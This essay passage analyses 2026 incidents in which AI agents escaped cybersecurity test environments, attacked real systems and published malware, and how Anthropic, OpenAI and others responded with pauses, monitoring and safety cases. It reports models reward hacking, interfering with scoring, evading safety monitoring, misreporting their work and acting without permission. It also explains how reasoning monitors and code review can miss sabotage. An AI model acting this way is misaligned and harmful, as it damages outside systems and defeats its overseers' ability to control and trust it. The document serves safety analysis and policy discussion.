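Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and reported three incidents on 30 July. In September it added a fourth, and a scan of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

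Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after rerunning Mythos 5 with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the faults as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

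According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. The total covers very different kinds of behaviour and is not a count of attempted sabotage. In the two best-documented cases, at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models seem to have put too much weight on finishing a task and too little on avoiding damage along the way.

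Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model escaped the environment it was confined to, interfered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave this way to the same degree. The experiment suggests that careless training can produce a model that works against its developer's controls without anyone intending it.

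### What the developers spent

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort before the scandal. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates its start to early April, when Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers and Anthropic's own use of agents had outgrown its usual controls. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards.

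If each of the 150 engineers spent three months on this, the total would be about 38 person-years, close to the 40 to 60 full-time equivalents that Chaver estimated for her whole shortlist. But most of the teams had finished by early summer, and much of their work would have been worth doing even if every model were trustworthy.

Also in April, Anthropic stopped changing the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Over about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including opportunities to cheat. Neither effort prevented the July disclosures, because Anthropic had given too little attention to tests run by outside partners. It then paused external cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks, and built a system that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

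OpenAI had also received its own warning. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a day before the company admitted its role in the break-in, describes how staff lost access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

OpenAI's response after July was much larger. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It moved staff to security and alignment and acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. In September, it again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments in which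 training resumed in October.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring at the same time. Before the break-in, other models checked the reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that went wrong. By November the checks covered every internal use of a model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Staff are expected to stop any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

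When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new system, the system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight. The September escape was a fairer test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the model had still reached the internet.

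On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safeguards before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make the argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries. Its guidelines recommend keeping records that agents cannot alter and having the developer's own models attack the enclosures meant to hold them. The guidelines cover training but not the later use of a model inside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

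### Market, scandal or regulators

Very little of this was a market like the one for guardrails, where companies buy protection from a vendor. The developers used their own engineers and computers, and much of what they gave up was progress on research and products that they delayed. There is some outside supply, since Nvidia offered an open-source platform for confining misaligned agents the day before OpenAI's guidelines came out. Nvidia can profit from the platform without charging for it because it sells the chips that agents run on.

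Developers have commercial reasons to want models that stay within their instructions. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not always tell users the truth about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers will pay for an agent that reports honestly and asks first, and some of the training that produces such an agent should also make sabotage less likely.

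But the July break-in shows that this motive had a limited effect before anyone was embarrassed. OpenAI already had safeguards for its customers that would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In a later test, the instructions and software around its public product cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had given a stronger, unreleased model less protection than the products it sold, as the externality argument would predict. Hugging Face, which wasn't OpenAI's customer in this case, suffered much of the harm.

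The timing suggests that scandal was the main reason for OpenAI's spending and for part of Anthropic's. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the company did not start reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the earliest incident then known. OpenAI was also responding to concerns about its next model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the August pause also followed early signs that the model might be dangerously good at hacking.

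Before July, regulation already covered some of the companies' internal use of models, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet Californian and European rules. It covers models used outside the company and "in some cases internally", where a model might evade oversight. These obligations did not prevent the break-in. They may have led the developers to disclose and repair faster, but the developers do not give a legal duty as the reason in their accounts of the pauses.

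Since then OpenAI has asked for stricter rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out the company's support for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later company post, gives part of the motive, which is that a developer that pauses alone can lose ground to its competitors. Such a company gains if its rivals have to pause too. OpenAI may also be right that voluntary restraint won't last, because competition continues after a scandal fades.

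### Where ordinary security helps

Many of the measures the developers adopted in this effort would restrain any insider. Anthropic lists three dangers behind its security work: the theft of models, its own models breaking out of its systems, and outsiders misusing its models or other companies' to attack Anthropic. It used the same measures against all three, reducing the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights, blocking unapproved outgoing connections from its computing clusters, and making internal services verify one another's identity. The table shows how far such measures apply to sabotage by models.

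| Measure | Disloyal employee | Agent hijacked by an attacker | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only to what the task requires | Limits what she can steal or damage | Limits what the attacker gains | Limits the damage, but not within the task itself |
| Blocked outgoing connections | Makes it harder to send files out | Cuts the agent off from the attacker | Makes it harder to escape or copy itself elsewhere |
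| Records of every action | Help to identify her, and may deter her | Help to trace the hostile text | Help to detect the behaviour, if the model can't alter them |
| A second approval | Requires a corrupt colleague | Works if the reviewer has not seen the same hostile text | Weak if the reviewer is a copy of the model |
| Checks beforehand | References and background checks | Tests with known attacks | Tests that the model may recognise as tests |

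The upper rows of the table cover ordinary computer security, which companies buy anyway. Chaver expected much of the work on her shortlist to be useful against terrorists, hostile states and rogue AI alike. Her prediction looks too pessimistic for ordinary security, because a developer that guards its weights against employees and criminals also gets some protection against its own models at no extra cost.

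Isolation also helps least where a model could do the most harm. A developer can train a model offline, as OpenAI now does, but the model becomes useful to the company only when it can read and change real code and start experiments. OpenAI says the model's alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system become more important at that point.

### Products that assume an honest model

Most security products for companies that use AI agents are designed for an honest model that somebody may trick. A guardrail searches incoming text for an attacker's instructions. CaMeL, the most secure single-agent design described earlier, keeps hostile text away from the model that plans the work, then carries out that model's plan. If the planning model itself is misaligned, there is no hostile text to find, and the harmful step is already in the plan. CaMeL's rules about where data may go would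 still apply, but they would not stop a harmful plan that complies with them.

Monitoring products come closer, since they watch what an agent does as well as what it reads, but they still have to judge why it acted. Anthropic tested several of its own monitors on records of its incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen did catch this behaviour. A monitor should not treat a model's own account of its actions as proof.

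The hardest case is a model that never leaves its permitted task. Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 changes a month to a developer's software, ten of them contain a deliberate weakness, and staff have time to examine 2% of all changes. The chance that they examine even one of the ten is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

They would then have to recognise the weakness and distinguish it from an honest mistake. The developer can have another model review every change, but a copy of the agent, or a model with similar training, may overlook the same things.

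An ordinary business has little reason to pay for a solution to this kind of sabotage. A shop's agent rarely has a chance to weaken the safety tests of a future model, and the shop can't inspect how its supplier trained the model. Only a few developers have both the problem and the means to study it. The incidents of 2026 didn't force them to solve it, because the agents involved were easy to spot once somebody looked. Chaver's prediction still holds here if the developers' own safety staff count as part of the AI safety community. Control evaluations, which Open Philanthropy favoured in 2025 and the Alignment Project invites in its first question, are aimed at models that might sabotage the companies that build them.

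Developers also can't properly meet the need for outside investigators. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of every serious incident, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It refuses payment from the companies it investigates, and an investigator who accepted it would be harder to believe. METR also admits that it had to consider whether harsh findings would discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. A philanthropist can pay the investigators' wages, but access to a company's records depends on the company's consent or a law that compels it.
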